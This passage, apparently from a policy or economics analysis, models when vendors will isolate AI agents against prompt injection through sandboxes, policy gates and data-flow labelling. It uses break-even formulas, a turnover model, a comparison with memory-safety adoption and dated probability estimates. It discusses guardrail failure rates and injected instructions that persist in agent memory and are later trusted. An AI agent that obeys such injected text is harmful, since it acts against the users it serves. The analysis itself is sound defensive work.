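Cheaper forms of isolation pay off sooner. A sandbox that used no extra tokens, lost one task in 200 and took $20,000 of staff time would cost $25,000 a year, so it would be worthwhile if it prevented just over a quarter of the company's $100,000 expected loss. A policy gate that used 37% more tokens, lost two tasks in 100 and took $60,000 to maintain would cost $117,000, more than the entire expected loss. A company that had already written its rules for human staff might spend much less on maintenance and find the gate worthwhile.

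| Pressure | Term it changes | Effect on isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers send more injections | *n* rises | Sooner |
| Guardrails improve | *p* falls | Later |
| Attackers improve | *p* rises | Sooner |
| Companies give agents more access | *L* rises | Sooner |
| Liability law, insurance and contracts shift losses to deployers | *b* rises | Sooner |
| Tokens get cheaper, or designs use fewer | *c* falls | Sooner |
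| Models work better within limits | *v* falls | Sooner |
| Vendors build isolation into their products | *e* falls | Sooner |

Better guardrails therefore delay isolation. If the failure rate in the example fell from 1% to 0.1%, the company's expected loss would fall to $10,000, less than the cost of even the $25,000 sandbox. The delay is reasonable if the lower rate holds up against real attackers, but a mistake if the rate comes only from a fixed test.

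Guardrails can also speed up the adoption of isolation. Codex's automatic reviewer, for example, handles exceptions to the sandbox, so the sandbox interrupts less work and users are less likely to switch it off. Whether guardrails delay isolation overall depends on whether this effect is larger than the delay they cause. For sandboxes it could easily be larger, because approval requests are one of their main drawbacks.

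The formula assumes that isolation stops every attack, so a design that stops only 80% should be credited with preventing only 80% of the loss. It also uses averages, and a small company that one attack could bankrupt might sensibly pay more than its average loss for protection. A major incident may also change deployers' estimates of *n* and *p* without changing the true values, which could make them isolate sooner for a while and then lose interest.

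### How quickly a new default reaches agents in use

After vendors start isolating new agents by default, companies will keep using older ones for some time. A simple model of the share of agents with isolation is

*s*(*t*) = *f* × (1 − e^(−*rt*))

Here *t* is the number of years since the default changed, *f* is the share of agents that will ever have isolation, and *r* is the rate at which companies replace or rebuild the agents they have. Solving for the time when half of all agents have isolation gives

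*t* = ln(*f* ÷ (*f* − 0.5)) ÷ *r*

| | *r* = 0.35 | *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.8 | 2.8 years | 19.6 years |
| *f* = 0.6 | 5.1 years | 35.8 years |

At *r* = 0.35, companies replace about 30% of the remaining older agents each year. At *r* = 0.05 they replace about 5%, which is closer to the rate at which they replace old systems software. If *f* is 0.5 or less, isolation never reaches half of all agents, however fast companies replace the older ones. Data-flow isolation could stay below half if most people want general assistants that act on whatever they read.

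These rates are assumptions, because nobody has published good data on how long companies keep an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of their 30 agents came out or gained major new abilities in 2024 or 2025, which suggests fast turnover. But fast turnover is typical of a young market, and it may slow once companies have built their procedures around particular agents.

The model also assumes that companies must replace each agent separately. A vendor that hosts an agent on its own servers can change the default for all its customers in a day. Agents that companies built themselves will change more slowly and, judging by the ones in the penetration tests, are also further from isolation.

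### The memory-safety timeline to 2047

Specialists expect similarly slow turnover in the move to memory safety. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* divides the transition into three periods and treats ordinary commercial products separately from security-critical systems, such as those in defence and national infrastructure.

| Period | Ordinary commercial products | Security-critical systems |
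|---|---|---|
| 2018–2027 | Leading companies widely use probabilistic defences such as address randomisation | Leading companies begin to use Rust, CHERI and some formal verification in new designs |
| 2028–2037 | New products increasingly have partial or complete deterministic memory safety | Nearly all new systems have deterministic memory safety |
| 2038–2047 | Nearly all new products have deterministic memory safety | Only small groups of old devices lack it |

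For ordinary products, the last period describes new releases, so products already in use would lag behind. If the turnover model started in 2018 with *f* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.05, only about 61% of systems in use would be memory-safe at the start of 2047.

Watson and colleagues assume that adoption follows current trends, but list events that could speed it up. Research could make it cheap to convert old code or prove it safe. Universities could train more programmers in the new methods, perhaps with grants and free CHERI hardware. Insurers could require better engineering before they cover a software company. Governments could coordinate new rules, a major attack could frighten an industry, or one sector's success could persuade others to follow. In the break-even formula, research and training lower *e*, while insurance and regulation raise *b*.

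They also list events that could stall it, such as premature mandates, large amounts of unsafe code from language models, endless waiting for cheaper tools, and early products that discourage buyers by failing to reduce attacks.

The first of the helpful events has partly happened. Since the timeline appeared in February 2025, AI has made machine-checked proofs about existing code much easier to produce, so the timeline's dates for ordinary products may now be too late. For agents, the most relevant risk on the second list is waiting. Recent results give deployers good reason to expect each new model to resist prompt injection better, so it may never seem like the right time to pay for a redesign.

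### How agents differ from old software

Isolating agents requires replacing much less old code than memory safety does. The billions of lines of C and C++ that make memory safety expensive took decades to write, while most agents are only a few years old. But the systems they connect to may be much older. An agent that works with a 20-year-old payment system inherits that system's permissions, which may be too broad for a gate to divide up.

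A few companies also have a great deal of influence, because almost every agent in the index uses a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When one of these companies makes the whole product, as OpenAI does with Codex, it can turn on a sandbox for every user. But many business agents combine a model from one company, a platform from another and settings written by the customer. Staufer and colleagues point out that none of these parties controls the whole system, so a change by the model supplier wouldn't isolate these agents.

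Putting an agent in a sandbox is also much easier than making a C program memory-safe. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents tools that confine every command from the agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi to a small Linux system. The simplest demonstration takes two commands. Copilot's sandbox uses a Microsoft program that translates one set of limits into the controls built into Windows, macOS and Linux, so other vendors could offer the same limits without writing them separately for each system.

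Retrofits differ in how much they cover. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares two agent systems: IronClaw, which confines tools the agent calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server, and NemoClaw, which puts the whole agent in a sandbox. Developers can sometimes close such gaps themselves. Bolin's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (2026) gives an example of running an MCP server inside Codex's sandbox.

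Compared with memory safety, the main disadvantage of isolating agents is that nobody has settled what the limits should be. Every C program can follow the same rule against accessing memory outside an allocated block, but the right rule for an email agent depends on whose email it is and what that person wants done. The Frontier Model Forum lists open problems that include giving an agent each permission only while a task needs it and establishing who the agent is acting for.

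This disadvantage affects the three kinds of isolation unequally. A sandbox needs only a list of folders and network addresses, and a vendor can guess most of it. A policy gate needs the customer's own rules, and data-flow isolation needs rules and correct labels. The first three differences should make containment spread much faster than memory safety did, but they should speed up the other two much less.

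### Estimates for each kind of isolation

The probabilities below are judgements based on this evidence. The turnover model can't produce them, because it starts only after the default has changed.

| Test | Chance if conditions are favourable | Chance if they aren't |
|---|---|---|
| Containment: by the end of 2028, at least three of the four programming agents above turn on a sandbox by default | 85%, if sandboxed commands rarely break | 50%, if vendors rely on reviewing models instead |
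| Policy gates: by the end of 2030, most major platforms for business agents block payments and similar actions unless a written rule allows them | 55%, if insurers or large buyers require it | 20%, if vendors leave the rules to customers |
| Data-flow isolation: by the end of 2032, most major email and office assistants track untrusted data and restrict its use by default | 35%, if email and document software supplies the labels and the extra cost is small | 10%, if developers still have to label data themselves |

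Containment needs only one more vendor to change an existing setting, so 50% is a cautious figure even for the unfavourable case. The main reason for doubt is that Anthropic has had a popular, working sandbox for some time and still leaves it off by default. If Anthropic or GitHub turns its sandbox on by default during 2027 and extends it to file tools and MCP servers, the higher estimate is probably right. If both sandboxes are still off by default at the end of 2027, or most Codex users have switched to full access, that estimate is too high. If the default changed at the end of 2027, half of the programming agents in use would have a sandbox by about October 2030, assuming the faster turnover rate.

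Policy gates should spread first in work that already has written rules, such as refunds and bookings. The unfavourable estimate is low because vendors of business platforms tend to leave protection to their customers. Early signs of progress would be ready-made rules for payments and customer-record changes that stay on unless an administrator removes them, and insurers asking about such rules when they price coverage. If vendors offered the rules and customers mostly set them to allow everything, that would count against the estimate, because it would suggest that writing rules wasn't the only obstacle.

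Data-flow isolation faces the most obstacles. It costs the most to run, and in the worked example it wasn't worthwhile even for a company that bore every loss. Its labels would also have to persist in an agent's memory. Anthropic warns that agents carry more and more text from one session to the next, so an attacker's instruction could reappear later, and a system that had lost the instruction's label might trust it.

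The clearest sign that this estimate is too low would be Microsoft turning on FIDES in Copilot, its office assistant, after independent attackers who knew the design had failed to beat it. If FIDES is still an experimental option at the end of 2028, even 35% will look too high. Guardrails could also make data-flow isolation unnecessary for most users if they failed less than once in 10,000 attempts against attackers who had practised on the same product. AI adds uncertainty in both directions. A model that could correctly label a company's data and write its policies would remove much of the engineering work, but a similar model would let attackers make more attempts and succeed in a larger share of them.
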